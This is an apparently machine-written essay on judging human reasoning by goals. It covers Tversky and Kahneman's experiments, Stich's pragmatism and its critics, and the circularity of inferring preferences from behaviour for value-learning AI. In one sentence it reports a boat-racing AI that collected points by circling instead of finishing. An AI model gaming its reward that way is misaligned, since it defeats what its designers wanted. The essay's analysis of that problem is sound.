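# The circularity of judging human reasoning by goals that must themselves be inferred

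## What standards are there for good reasoning, and where do goals come in?

Psychologists and philosophers use "rationality" to mean a property of reasoning that comes in degrees. Psychologists study how people form beliefs and make decisions, while philosophers have mostly asked how people ought to. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) combines these questions in what it calls the evaluative project, which is to determine how far actual reasoning measures up to good reasoning. One attractive standard is that people reason well when their reasoning helps them reach their goals. But goals can't be observed directly, which is also a problem for engineers who want AI systems to learn what people want by watching them.

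### Two experiments

Evaluating human reasoning became contentious in the 1970s, when Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists began to report that ordinary people, and quite a few experts, broke elementary rules of probability on simple questions. Their best-known example is the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people a short sketch of Linda, a fictitious woman of 31 who was single, clever and outspoken, had a philosophy degree, and as a student had joined anti-nuclear marches and worried about social justice. The subjects then ranked eight statements about her by probability. The two that mattered were that Linda is a bank teller and that Linda is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

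Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Yet 89% of the students without statistical training ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school. When the list contained only these two statements, 85% of 142 undergraduates still chose the feminist bank teller.

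Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance. When they asked other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, which is a reasonable judgment of resemblance. They then tried to reduce the error. Rewording the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist lowered the error rate to 57%. Offering $10 for a winning bet on one of the statements lowered it to 56%, although a bet on the bank teller wins whenever the other bet wins and sometimes when it loses. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the rate was 36%, on a version that used rating scales.

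Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the effect in a preregistered study of 1,032 people, published in *Meta-Psychology*, though a companion description of a man called James did not produce it. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the format of the question. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite an error rate of 22% when subjects are asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description, and only 9% in one poker-chip game where they could work out the odds.

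In the other experiment, where more is at stake, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School a question in 1978. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about them?

We can find the answer by counting people. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, assuming the test never misses a case. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is about 50. Only one of the 51 people who test positive is ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, report that 18% of the Harvard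 group got it right, almost half said 95%, and the mean answer was 56%. They also point out that the question leaves out the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive. This is a flaw, but 95% would still be wrong, because a test that missed some cases would make the correct figure lower than 2%.

Medical training still hasn't eliminated the problem. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, with the sensitivity included. On each problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with many earlier ones.

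### Three standards

After the Linda experiments, one student granted that the conjunction rule was valid but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The remark has some merit, because calling an answer wrong means judging it by a standard, and the student had not agreed to the one being used. Samuels and colleagues make the point with a comparison to grammar. French and Chinese speakers follow different rules, and it makes no sense to ask whose rules are better. Asking the same about two people who follow different rules of reasoning does seem to make sense, but only because whoever asks has some standard in mind, perhaps without noticing.

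Psychologists in Tversky and Kahneman's tradition have mostly used a rule-based standard: good reasoning conforms to the rules of logic and probability. The philosopher Edward Stein named this view the Standard Picture. It makes short work of Linda. The conjunction rule is a rule of probability, most subjects broke it, and so they reasoned badly. (Whether the subjects understood the question as the experimenters did is a separate dispute.)

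A truth-based standard, which philosophers call reliabilism, rates reasoning by its tendency to produce true beliefs. Following the rules of probability doesn't guarantee true beliefs. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These probabilities correctly add up to 100%, but the belief is false and deadly. The paper cites an estimate that a similar belief within the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS, but also gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, breaks a rule of probability yet is much closer to the truth.

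By the goal-based standard, reasoning is good to the extent that it helps the reasoner get what they value for its own sake. Philosophers call this pragmatism about cognitive evaluation, and Stephen Stich is its best-known recent defender. True beliefs are often a means to what people want, but not the only one. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, argues for distinguishing accuracy from achieving goals, because saving time and effort also matters and a false belief can sometimes serve a person's interests.

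Breaking the rules might itself cost people money. Textbooks warn of the "money pump", a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will therefore pay for a series of swaps that ends with the item they started with. Arkes and colleagues reviewed 107 articles and found no demonstration of anyone being exploited continually in this way. They also reviewed 1,036 articles on a related inconsistency, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether the inconsistency cost people anything, and in those four, trading against the subjects soon reduced the inconsistency or its cost. With so few tests, there is little evidence either that these inconsistencies harm people or that they are harmless.

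The diagnosis problem shows how far the three standards can diverge. Suppose a doctor sees a positive test and, like almost half of the Harvard group, puts the chance of disease at 95%. She is relying on the test's error rate and ignoring how common the disease is. This is her cognitive strategy, a way of forming beliefs that she could replace with another.

By the rule-based standard the strategy is faulty wherever she uses it, because Bayes' rule requires the prevalence and she leaves it out.

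By the truth-based standard, whether she reasons well depends on where she works. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, she will believe that 51 of every 1,000 people are almost certainly ill, and she will be wrong about 50 of them. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients tested have the disease, 500 of every 1,000 are ill and test positive, and 25 of the healthy ones also test positive. Her belief is then true in 500 of 525 cases, or 95%, so her number is right too. She would give the same answer anywhere, so her accuracy in the clinic doesn't show that she is tacitly using the correct prevalence. Prevalence matters just as much for real tests. Hefter and colleagues cite official German figures for a rapid coronavirus test, in which a positive result meant a 2.0% chance of infection when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus and an 81.6% chance when one in ten had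 it.

The goal-based standard judges the doctor in the screening programme by how she acts on her beliefs about positive patients, even though nearly all of those beliefs are false. She has to decide whether to order a follow-up. If she wants for her patients whatever they want for themselves, a follow-up is worth having when the chance of disease, multiplied by the benefit of catching it, exceeds the burden of the follow-up. If the follow-up is a second blood test and the disease is fatal unless caught early, the benefit may be a thousand times the burden, and then a chance of one in a thousand is enough. The doctor, who believes the chance is 95%, orders the blood test, and so does a colleague who has worked out that it is 2%. As long as she doesn't frighten her patients by telling them her figure, they do as well as his, and she has saved herself a calculation. Judged by goals, her strategy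 is no worse than Bayes' rule here and perhaps a little better.

But some follow-ups are more harmful. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* discusses prenatal screening, where a positive result leads by default to a further procedure with its own risks. A pregnant woman might accept those risks only if the chance of an abnormality were above 10%. If the doctor's strategy leads him to tell her the chance is 95% when it is really 2%, she goes ahead with a procedure she would otherwise have refused. Another woman, who would accept the procedure at any chance above 1%, loses nothing by the same mistake because she would have gone ahead anyway. The test, the prevalence and the reasoning are the same in both cases, so whether the mistake does harm depends on what each woman wants.

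The first two verdicts did not require asking either woman what she wanted. That is convenient, but the truth-based standard does not exclude goals entirely. Sosis and Bishop note that a good predator detector should tolerate many false alarms so that it never misses a lion, presumably because missing a lion is worse than running from a shadow. Bishop's own version of reliabilism also requires that reasoning deal with matters significant to the reasoner. The goal-based standard, however, cannot produce any verdict until somebody supplies the goals.

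### Why the builders of value learners need to spot mistakes

Some AI researchers want to build value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, words or other evidence, and then act on what they infer. The researchers favour this approach because goals are hard to write down correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which an AI system, given the score as its goal, never finished the course because it had found a way to collect points by crashing round in circles. Since designers can fail to state what they want even for a boat race, it may be safer for the system to infer people's goals by observing them.

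Armstrong and Mindermann describe the task with three terms. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. A reward function represents the agent's goals numerically by assigning a value to each action in each situation. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, determining how an agent with those goals will behave, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. An observer can watch the policy but has to infer the planner and the reward function.

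Suppose a value learner watches the doctor order the risky prenatal procedure after every positive result. On one reading, her planner is sound, and her reward function gives so much more weight to detecting an abnormality than to the safety of the pregnancy that even a 2% chance justifies the procedure. On another, she cares a great deal about the pregnancy, but her planner neglects prevalence. If the learner adopts the first reading, it will help her by arranging the procedures faster. If the second is right, it should show her the 2% figure and hold off on arranging them. A learner that picks the wrong reading will work efficiently toward something she does not want.

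Designers could avoid the choice by building a system that merely copies her policy, but it would also copy the mistake, and it would be of little use where it had to do better than she does or handle cases she has never seen. A common compromise is to assume noisy rationality, a model in which people pick better options more often and slip at random. Random slips tend to average out over many observations. Neglect of prevalence skews choices in the same direction every time, so a system that models all errors as random will mistake it for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann object to the model in general because people depart from rationality systematically, and their repeated bad choices distort the inference.

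To judge people's reasoning by how well it serves their goals, an evaluator must first know those goals. But evaluators usually infer goals from behaviour, which requires a view of how well the people reason.

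## What does the goal-based standard say, and what must an evaluator know to use it?

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments made Stephen Stich wonder how people could learn to reason better. To answer that, he needed to know which changes would count as improvements. He set out his answer, the goal-based standard, in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich, 1990). A year later four philosophers, L. J. Cohen, Alvin Goldman, Gilbert Harman and William Lycan, criticised the book in a journal symposium, and Stich replied to each of them. Much of his case consists of arguing that neither justification nor truth is what we really want from our reasoning, which leaves only the things we value for their own sake.

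### The Genie's offers

In Stich's 1991 summary of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a Genie offers to change how our minds form and revise beliefs. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. We can ignore practical obstacles and need only decide which offers to accept. Stich thinks that most people would find neither especially tempting once they saw clearly what was on offer, although both sound attractive.

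He distinguishes two kinds of value. Something has intrinsic value for a person who values it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who values it for what it leads to. More justified beliefs are worth having only if they have at least one of these kinds of value.

To show that they may not be, Stich borrows Goldman's analysis of what "justified" ordinarily means. On this account, a belief is justified if the psychological process behind it would produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs in "normal worlds", worlds that fit our general picture of what the world is like. But one could just as well use the proportion in the actual world, or change some other part of the definition. Each change gives a slightly different notion, which we might call JUSTIFIED*, and it is a historical accident that our language contains one of these notions and not another. Stich says he would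 not know how to choose if the Genie offered him either more justified beliefs or more JUSTIFIED* ones.

Goldman suggested that if other cultures evaluate beliefs differently, we could add their notions to our own. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (Stich, 1991), a reply to his critics, Stich distinguishes being able to apply a notion from caring about the result. Someone could become very good at ranking beliefs by how well they agree with a venerated text without valuing a high rank.

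The argument about truth is similar, but it needs some theory of meaning. If a belief is a state of the brain, it can be true or false only if something pairs it with a possible state of affairs. Stich calls this pairing an interpretation function. His example is the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water." Our usual function pairs one part of this belief with a certain ancient sage and another part with H2O, so the belief is true if that sage drank H2O. A different function pairs the second part with "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Under this function, the belief is TRUE* if the sage drank either liquid. Our usual function depends on complicated causal chains between concepts and things, and Stich sees nothing special about it except that we inherited it.

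The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A change that brings more true beliefs is worth accepting only if true beliefs have intrinsic or instrumental value.
2. Truth is one member of a large family of similar notions (TRUE*, TRUE** and so on), and only historical accident has singled it out.
3. Most people who understand this will not value true beliefs for their own sake.
4. Nobody has shown that true beliefs are a better means to what people want than TRUE* ones, and some members of the family would probably serve us better.
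5. So most people have no reason to prefer the change that brings more true beliefs.

Step 3 is a prediction about people that could easily be wrong. Stich himself remarked in 1988 that many people care deeply whether their beliefs are true. Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. Solomon (1994), in a review of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, points out that Stich shows only that an occasional sentence could be true and yet false*, not that the whole set of true beliefs differs much from the whole set of TRUE* ones. We might therefore give up the idea that one set is uniquely correct and still care about truth much as before. Stich's own example supports her. There is no XYZ, so "Thales drank water" is TRUE* in exactly the circumstances in which it is true, and a Genie who offered more TRUE* beliefs of this kind would be offering the same beliefs. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition*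 similarly argues that it makes no practical difference which of these notions a natural language uses.

For step 4, Stich gives the example of Harry, who correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. Had he believed that it left at 8:15, he would have lived. Labinaz (2016) replies in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* that a false belief would have saved Harry only by accident. This seems right, given that Stich wants to compare ways of reasoning and not single beliefs. People who habitually believed that planes leave half an hour later than they do would miss a great many flights, and very few of them would be saved by it. Labinaz adds that Stich never describes a truth-like property that would serve people better than truth, or explains how anyone could aim at it.

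Two of the symposium critics tried to defend truth in other ways. Lycan agreed that truth is not a specially interesting notion but compared it to driving on the right, where either side would do as long as everyone chose the same one, and switching is expensive. Stich replies that a road has only two sides but there are a great many truth-like notions, so we might improve ours in small steps. Lycan also doubted that natural selection could have given us anything much better than methods that tend toward truth. Stich suspects that it didn't give us even those, though he admits that neither of them has much evidence.

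Harman distinguished two notions of truth and argued that Stich's case fails against the "immanent" one, which applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought. Stich replies with the example of a schoolboy who lacks the concept of valence. The Genie offers him new scientific concepts, along with beliefs that leading scientists share. A boy who valued immanent truth would have to refuse, because none of those beliefs could be true in his current language of thought.

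The critics seem to have the stronger case about truth overall, but as Solomon observes, Stich's positive proposal doesn't depend on the outcome of that argument. People who still care about truth after hearing about TRUE* can count it among the things they value, along with their health and their children.

### The criterion

Stich's criterion, which Kornblith (1993) quotes in full in *Epistemic Normativity*, compares systems of cognitive processes, meaning whole sets of cognitive strategies. The better system is the one more likely to bring about what a particular person values intrinsically. Stich's examples of such values are health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. The person is whoever's interests matter for the evaluation, usually someone who uses the system or might use it. When Smith's reasoning is in question, Smith's values count, so it is clear why Smith should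 care about the result. Kornblith rejects the criterion but agrees that this is a real advantage over Goldman's approach. An analysis of the word "justified" can't explain why anyone should want to be justified.

Stich allows for exceptions, and the doctor who ignores prevalence is probably one, because her patients live with the results of her reasoning. If a medical school is deciding how to train doctors, the patients' interests are presumably the relevant ones. If the doctor is wondering whether the habit suits her, her own interests are relevant, and she may care a good deal about finishing her clinic on time. An evaluator therefore has to know what the evaluation is for before asking what anyone values.

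To apply the criterion, Stich tells us to estimate how likely each system is to lead to each possible outcome, multiply each probability by a number for how much the person values that outcome, and add up the results. This is the usual formula for expected value,

EV(s) = Σ P(o | s) × V(o),

where s is the cognitive system, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | s) is the probability of an outcome if the person uses the system, and V(o) is the outcome's value to that person.

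We can apply this to the two pregnant women, whose thresholds for accepting the risky follow-up were 10% and 1%. Suppose each has had a positive result and, as in the Harvard problem, only one positive result in 51 is correct. The probabilities are then the same for both women, and only V differs. If we set the burden of the procedure at 1, finding an abnormality is worth 10 to the woman with the 10% threshold and 100 to the woman with the 1% threshold. A doctor who ignores prevalence leads both to have the procedure. For the first woman, this has an expected value of 10/51 − 1, or about −0.8, whereas Bayes' rule would have led her to decline, for a value of 0. For the second, ignoring prevalence has an expected value of 100/51 − 1, or about +0.96. Bayes' rule leads her to the same choice but takes more effort, so it is a slightly worse strategy for her.

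This makes good reasoning relative to the reasoner. Stich accepts that one system may be better for him and another for someone else. He finds this no more worrying than relativism about diets or investment strategies, a comparison that Sosis and Bishop quote. Edward Stein thought that such a view would lead to "anything goes", but even Labinaz, who is critical of the criterion, considers that conclusion too extreme. Once we have settled on Smith, his values and his circumstances, it is a matter of fact which system serves him best, and he can be wrong about it, just as a person can follow a diet that is wrong for him without knowing it.

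The criterion is also comparative. Stich suggests that people reason well if their cognitive system is at least as good as any feasible alternative, meaning any that people could use under some appropriate set of constraints. To criticise someone's reasoning, an evaluator has to identify an alternative that is both better and feasible. This rules out some familiar criticisms, such as that people fail to check all their beliefs for consistency. Logic seems to require that all of a person's beliefs be consistent, but Sosis and Bishop cite a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak that shows why checking them all isn't feasible. A computer that tested each possible combination of true and false in the time light takes to cross a proton could not get through the combinations for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years.

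The doctor who ignores prevalence has less of an excuse. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that most people solve diagnosis problems in accordance with Bayes' rule when the problem is stated in numbers of people instead of probabilities. She could restate the problem this way with pencil and paper, so she has at least one feasible strategy that is better, provided that a wrong figure could harm her patients.

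It is less clear which constraints are appropriate. Labinaz quotes Stich's answer that we should look at what we might do as a result of the evaluation. A medical school revising its curriculum could treat anything students can learn in a term as feasible. A hospital with money for software could include the software. The same doctor might then pass the school's evaluation and fail the hospital's, although neither evaluator has made a mistake.

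### What the evaluator has to find out

To apply the criterion to Smith, an evaluator must know what Smith intrinsically values, the circumstances in which he reasons, which alternatives are feasible for him, and what each would lead to in the long run.

The circumstances matter because a strategy that works in one environment can fail in another, as the doctor's did when she moved from the clinic to the screening programme. Samuels and colleagues list some environments an evaluator might choose: those our evolutionary ancestors lived in, all those people might find themselves in, only those outside the laboratory, or only those where people have had a minimum of schooling. They doubt there is a principled way to choose and think the choice could well change the verdict.

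Long-run effects are even harder to assess. Sosis and Bishop imagine a student who concludes that one summer class will be more enjoyable than another and, as a result, becomes an unhappy lawyer instead of a flourishing doctor. Nobody could have predicted this, yet it may matter more to what she values than any other result of her reasoning. The truth-based standard is easier to apply, because an evaluator usually only needs to check whether a strategy tracks regularities in the local environment.

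An evaluator must know how much Smith values each thing on his list relative to the others, as well as what is on it. Both pregnant women rank the possible outcomes in the same order: having the procedure and finding a real abnormality, then having no procedure, then having the procedure and finding no abnormality. They differ only in how much more they value one outcome than another, and this alone reversed the ranking of the two strategies. The evaluator must weigh even things that are hard to compare, such as Smith's health and his children's happiness, and Stich concedes that comparing intrinsic goals is "no easy task". The evaluator can't simply ask Smith, because he may be mistaken about what he values for its own sake. Solomon, citing a talk by Kahneman, adds that people misjudge how much future outcomes will be worth to them.

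Stich acknowledges these difficulties. In a paper with Samuels and a third colleague, he concludes that judging reasoning by its consequences, while taking people's limited resources into account, makes it extremely difficult to say whether people reason badly. The paper also concludes that we are still a long way from knowing how rational human beings are.

### Does the argument against truth also count against the goals?

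Harman wrote in the symposium that one could easily turn Stich's argument against caring about truth into an argument against caring whether one's desires come true. He left the details to the reader. Goldman made a similar suggestion. If they are right, Stich's standard has a serious problem, because he rejects truth in favor of judging reasoning by goals, and the same argument would be a reason to reject goals too.

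The same argument might apply to desires. A desire, like a belief, is presumably a brain state, and it needs an interpretation function to pair it with the state of affairs that would satisfy it. On the usual function, only H2O satisfies a thirsty person's desire for water, but on another, either H2O or XYZ will SATISFY* it. The usual function is as much an accident here as it was for beliefs, so it is unclear why anyone should care about having satisfied desires rather than SATISFIED* ones.

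Stich says the objection worried him for a long time, but that he has never managed to fill in the details. He answers by returning to the Genie, who changes minds and not the world. The parallel offer would therefore be to change how we form desires, so that the world as it is satisfies more of them. Stich compares this to Stoicism. If we can't have what we want, the Genie will help us want something else, and Stich says that "for most of us, that's not even tempting."

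This is true, but it is an odd defence, since Harman could agree with it. He had said that the argument would show that we shouldn't care whether our desires come true, and Stich has just described people who would turn down a higher proportion of satisfied desires. The criterion avoids the objection because it counts the things a person values, not satisfied desires. The mother of a sick child wants the child to recover, and she would be horrified by an offer to make her stop minding. The example also suggests that we should judge a change in someone's reasoning by the values they had before it, at least when the change would alter those values. Stich doesn't draw this conclusion, but his criterion seems to need it, because otherwise the Genie could make any strategy look good by changing what its user wants.

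Harman's objection still has some force against an outside evaluator. The mother can act on her desire without a theory of what it refers to, but someone evaluating her reasoning has to interpret her in order to say which state of affairs she wants. The interpretation makes no difference in the case of water and XYZ, but it does when a patient asks her doctors to do everything possible. She may want to live longer, or to know that nobody has given up on her, and a treatment could easily provide one without the other. The evaluator must decide which she means before asking whether her reasoning helps her get it.

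### Can anyone pursue a goal without the truth?

Kornblith's objection has lasted better than most of the others. Nearly three decades later McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, called Kornblith's paper a classic. The paper's central example is a choice between two toasters. To choose sensibly, a person has to work out what each toaster would do, how much those results matter to them, and which total is larger. The answer is of interest only if they work these things out correctly. Suppose the person cares only about happiness and has adopted the cognitive system that best promotes it. Kornblith assumes that such a system produces mostly false beliefs, because Stich's proposal would be uninteresting if the system produced the same beliefs as a truth-seeking one. The person will then believe whatever is most pleasant to believe about the toasters, and will probably buy the wrong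 one. So people have reason to want true beliefs whatever else they want.

Kornblith's argument confuses a system that produces pleasant beliefs with one that produces happiness. Someone with pleasant beliefs about a faulty toaster may end up with a kitchen fire, and Stich's criterion counts the fire against the system. To score well, a system would have to be accurate wherever a mistake would do harm. It could still differ from a truth-seeking system in ways that matter, as when the doctor skips a calculation that would not have changed what she did. Kornblith has therefore shown that the goal-based standard will usually favour true beliefs, but not that it defeats itself. In a note he anticipates a different reply, that weighing costs and benefits requires some property related to truth rather than truth itself. This reply would be more persuasive if Stich had described a related property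 that guides practical choices better than truth does.

One part of the example does bear on knowing the goals. Among the things that the toaster buyer gets wrong, Kornblith includes what the buyer values. A system that favours pleasant beliefs will produce pleasant beliefs about one's own values too. If an evaluator then asks the buyer what matters to them and uses the answer to judge the system, the system has helped to choose the standard by which it is judged. Kornblith makes a related point about people who evaluate themselves: those who have given up a truth-seeking system will be unable to tell, when they come to reconsider, whether the change was a good one even by their own standards. (Whether anyone can assess reasoning without relying on their own is a separate problem.)

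Even under Kornblith's own proposal, the evaluator still has to know something about the person's goals. He would judge reasoning by its tendency to produce true beliefs, on the grounds that these are worth having whatever a person values. But he grants that speed matters too, since a perfectly accurate system that took too long to reach its conclusions would be of little use. How much accuracy to give up for speed depends on what is at stake. A rough figure was good enough for the doctor ordering a harmless blood test, but not for the woman with the 10% threshold.

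Kornblith also complains that Stich leaves nothing distinctively epistemic in the evaluation. We ordinarily think that someone could have good reason, all things considered, to reason badly. If one could secure world peace by committing some epistemic impropriety, Kornblith says, it would surely be worth doing. For Stich this makes no sense, because any way of reasoning that brings about what we most value is good reasoning. Sosis and Bishop quote his reply that there are no special cognitive values: "There are just values." The dispute may be partly about the word "epistemic", but Stich's position makes the evaluator's job harder, because none of a person's values can be set aside as irrelevant. An assessment of the doctor's diagnostic habits, for example, would have to consider their effect on her marriage.

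### People who want different things

Labinaz argues that the criterion can't always be used, although it is meant to apply to everybody. It doesn't separate worthwhile goals from worthless ones. He also asks how we can decide which available strategy is best when two people face the same problem but value different things.

Stich could reply that we don't have to. Nobody thinks the theory of nutrition has failed because two people need different diets, and the criterion gives a separate result for each pregnant woman. He also holds that the goals are the reasoner's own, so he would not want a criterion under which some of them count as worthless.

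The difficulty is more serious when one answer has to serve both women. A medical school can't teach its students a different method for every patient. In the example, Bayes' rule is the obvious choice, because the woman with the 10% threshold avoids a procedure she doesn't want, while the only drawback for the woman with the 1% threshold is some extra arithmetic for her doctor. In other cases, a strategy that helps some people will do real harm to others, and the school must then weigh one person's values against another's. The criterion provides no common scale for comparing them. The calculation above set the burden of the procedure at 1 for both women only for convenience, and the burden may be far greater for one of them.

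Labinaz's argument is strongest when the values are unspecified rather than merely different. The criterion then gives no answer. An evaluator could know the prevalence, the test's error rate, the procedure's risks and every method the doctor could have used, and still be unable to say whether ignoring prevalence harmed either woman.

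## Where exactly is the circle, and is it vicious?

Three different loops arise when people judge reasoning by goals, and they are easy to confuse. In the familiar evidential loop, an evaluator needs the goals to grade the reasoning and the grade to infer the goals. The definitional loop arises if, as many philosophers hold, a person's real goals are those they would have if they reasoned well. Good reasoning is then part of the definition of the goals used to measure it. The self-assessment loop arises because nobody can evaluate reasoning without reasoning.

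A circle is vicious if reasoning around it gives no reason to prefer one answer to its rivals. Each circle needs its own test, because evidence that would settle one can leave the others unresolved.

### The lottery ticket

A man pays $2 for a lottery ticket that returns $1 on average. If money is all he wants from it, the purchase is a mistake. But perhaps he enjoys the days before the draw, when he can think about what he would do with the prize. If that enjoyment is worth more than $1 to him, the purchase is sensible, much like buying a cinema ticket, which returns no money at all. We saw only the purchase, which fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it alone whether he made a mistake.

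An evaluator who starts from either description will find no reason to give it up. If she assumes that he wants only money, she will conclude from the purchase that he handles probabilities badly. That explains the purchase, so she has no reason to take it as a sign that he values anything else. If she assumes instead that he reasons well, she will conclude that he values the thrill at more than a dollar, which makes the purchase reasonable, as she had assumed.

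A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let t be what the thrill is worth to him in dollars, and let m be the amount by which he overestimates the average return. He thinks the ticket returns 1 + m dollars, so if he buys whenever a ticket seems worth its price, he will buy this one when

1 + m + t ≥ 2, or m + t ≥ 1.

Whether buying serves his goals depends on t alone, because on average he comes out t − 1 dollars ahead. The purchase does rule out a man who knows the odds and gets no thrill, since m and t would then both be zero. We might also learn by watching him that he would pay at most $3 for the same ticket. Then m + t = 2, but we still could not determine m and t separately. He may know the odds and get $2 worth of thrill, in which case each $2 ticket leaves him a dollar better off. He may get no thrill and believe that the ticket returns $3, in which case each one costs him a dollar.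 Or the thrill may be worth $1.50 and his overestimate may be 50 cents. He is then wrong about the lottery, but at a price of $2 his error does him no harm. Explaining the odds would save money for the man who gets no thrill but would not help the man who already knows them.

Circular dependence is not a problem in itself. Suppose we know only that two positive numbers, x and y, multiply to 12. We need y to find x, and x to find y. If we guess that x is 6, then y must be 2, which in turn makes x 6. We get our guess back, as we would if we had guessed 4 or 100. Now suppose we also learn that x is one more than y. Each number still depends on the other, but only x = 4 and y = 3 fit.

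We can even find that pair by going round the circle. If we again guess that x is 6, dividing 12 by 6 gives a y of 2, and adding one gives a new x of 3. Repeating these two steps gives x values of 5, then about 3.4, 4.5, 3.6 and 4.3, which keep closing in on 4. The procedure is as circular as before, but we now have enough information for it to correct a bad guess.

The evaluator's real problem is therefore underdetermination, meaning she has too few constraints for the number of unknowns. Circularity and underdetermination often occur together, but they are different problems. For example, a size 9 footprint at a burglary fits thousands of people, so it can't identify the burglar by itself, but using it as evidence isn't circular.

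A further constraint helps only if it is independent of the ones we have. Learning that x² times y² is 144 would add nothing for positive numbers, because it follows from what we already knew. Watching the man buy the same ticket every Friday adds nothing either, because each purchase again shows only that m + t is at least 1. (Counting constraints is only a rough guide. If we had learned that x and y add up to 7, we still could not have said which was 3 and which was 4.) Evidence about m or t separately would help. If we somehow knew that he puts the average return at $1.20, then m would be 0.20, t would be 1.80, and his $2 ticket would be a good buy.

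So the evidential loop is vicious unless something can supply a second constraint. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour supplies only one, however much of it we observe, so another would have to come from something other than behaviour. Real people also have many more unknowns than this man does. They care about many things to different degrees, and misjudging odds is only one of the ways they can go wrong.

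### Goals that depend on good reasoning

Suppose we do find a second constraint, and it shows the thrill is worth $1.50 to him. He gets the thrill only because he imagines he has a decent chance of winning, and he would feel nothing if he took in how small the chance is. The ticket therefore leaves him 50 cents better off by the goals he has, but a dollar worse off by the goals he would have if he were better informed. An evaluator who could read his mind would still have to decide which goals to use.

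Sosis and Bishop explain why many philosophers would choose the better informed preferences. People sometimes value a thing for its own sake because they misunderstand it. Their examples are a political ideal such as economic freedom, a character trait such as total honesty, and a spouse. Someone who learned all the facts might stop valuing any of these, or even find that it had been harming them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the similar example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though the marriage would be doomed. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something they would enjoy. Sobel imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. The natural remedy is to count only idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if fully informed and reasoning well.

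This remedy makes the goals harder to know. Sosis and Bishop point out that, under it, some things a person values for their own sake do not count as intrinsic values, while some things the person does not yet value do count. Even a complete and honest list of everything Smith values would therefore be wrong, and an evaluator would have to work out what a better informed Smith would want, which Smith himself may be unable to say. They remark that it would be ironic if pragmatism, which rates reasoning by its usefulness, failed because it could not give useful advice.

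Some mistakes can be identified without idealising anyone's preferences. Suppose a man who wants water reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Knowing what is in the glass is enough to see his mistake, and correcting it leaves his goal unchanged. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they confuse it with this kind of correction. Those who favour idealising usually want it to do more than that. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman is passionate about a cause but would reject the passion if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend, so correcting her changes her goal.

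The best-known theories of this kind are full-information accounts of what is good for a person. In a 1979 book, the philosopher Richard Brandt described a form of utilitarianism in which, according to gwern's summary, *Against utilitarianism*, utility is the degree to which a life satisfies the desires of the person's ideal, fully informed self. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, quoted in a LessWrong essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and was "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality." The double "want" matters because the two selves can have different desires. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts. His fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would want him to do so.

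These are theories of what is good for people, and there is nothing circular about them as they stand. The circle appears when someone combines an account like Railton's with the goal-based standard:

- Good reasoning, for Smith, is reasoning that serves Smith's idealised preferences.
- Smith's idealised preferences are what he would want if he were fully informed and reasoned well.

To judge whether Smith reasons well, we must know what he would want if he reasoned well. But to know that, we must already know what reasoning well is, so we can't answer either question first.

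We could try treating the two statements as a pair of equations. For any way of reasoning, we would work out what Smith would come to want if he used it with full information, and then check whether it serves those wants at least as well as any alternative would. If only one way of reasoning passed, the definitions would pick it out, and the circle would be harmless.

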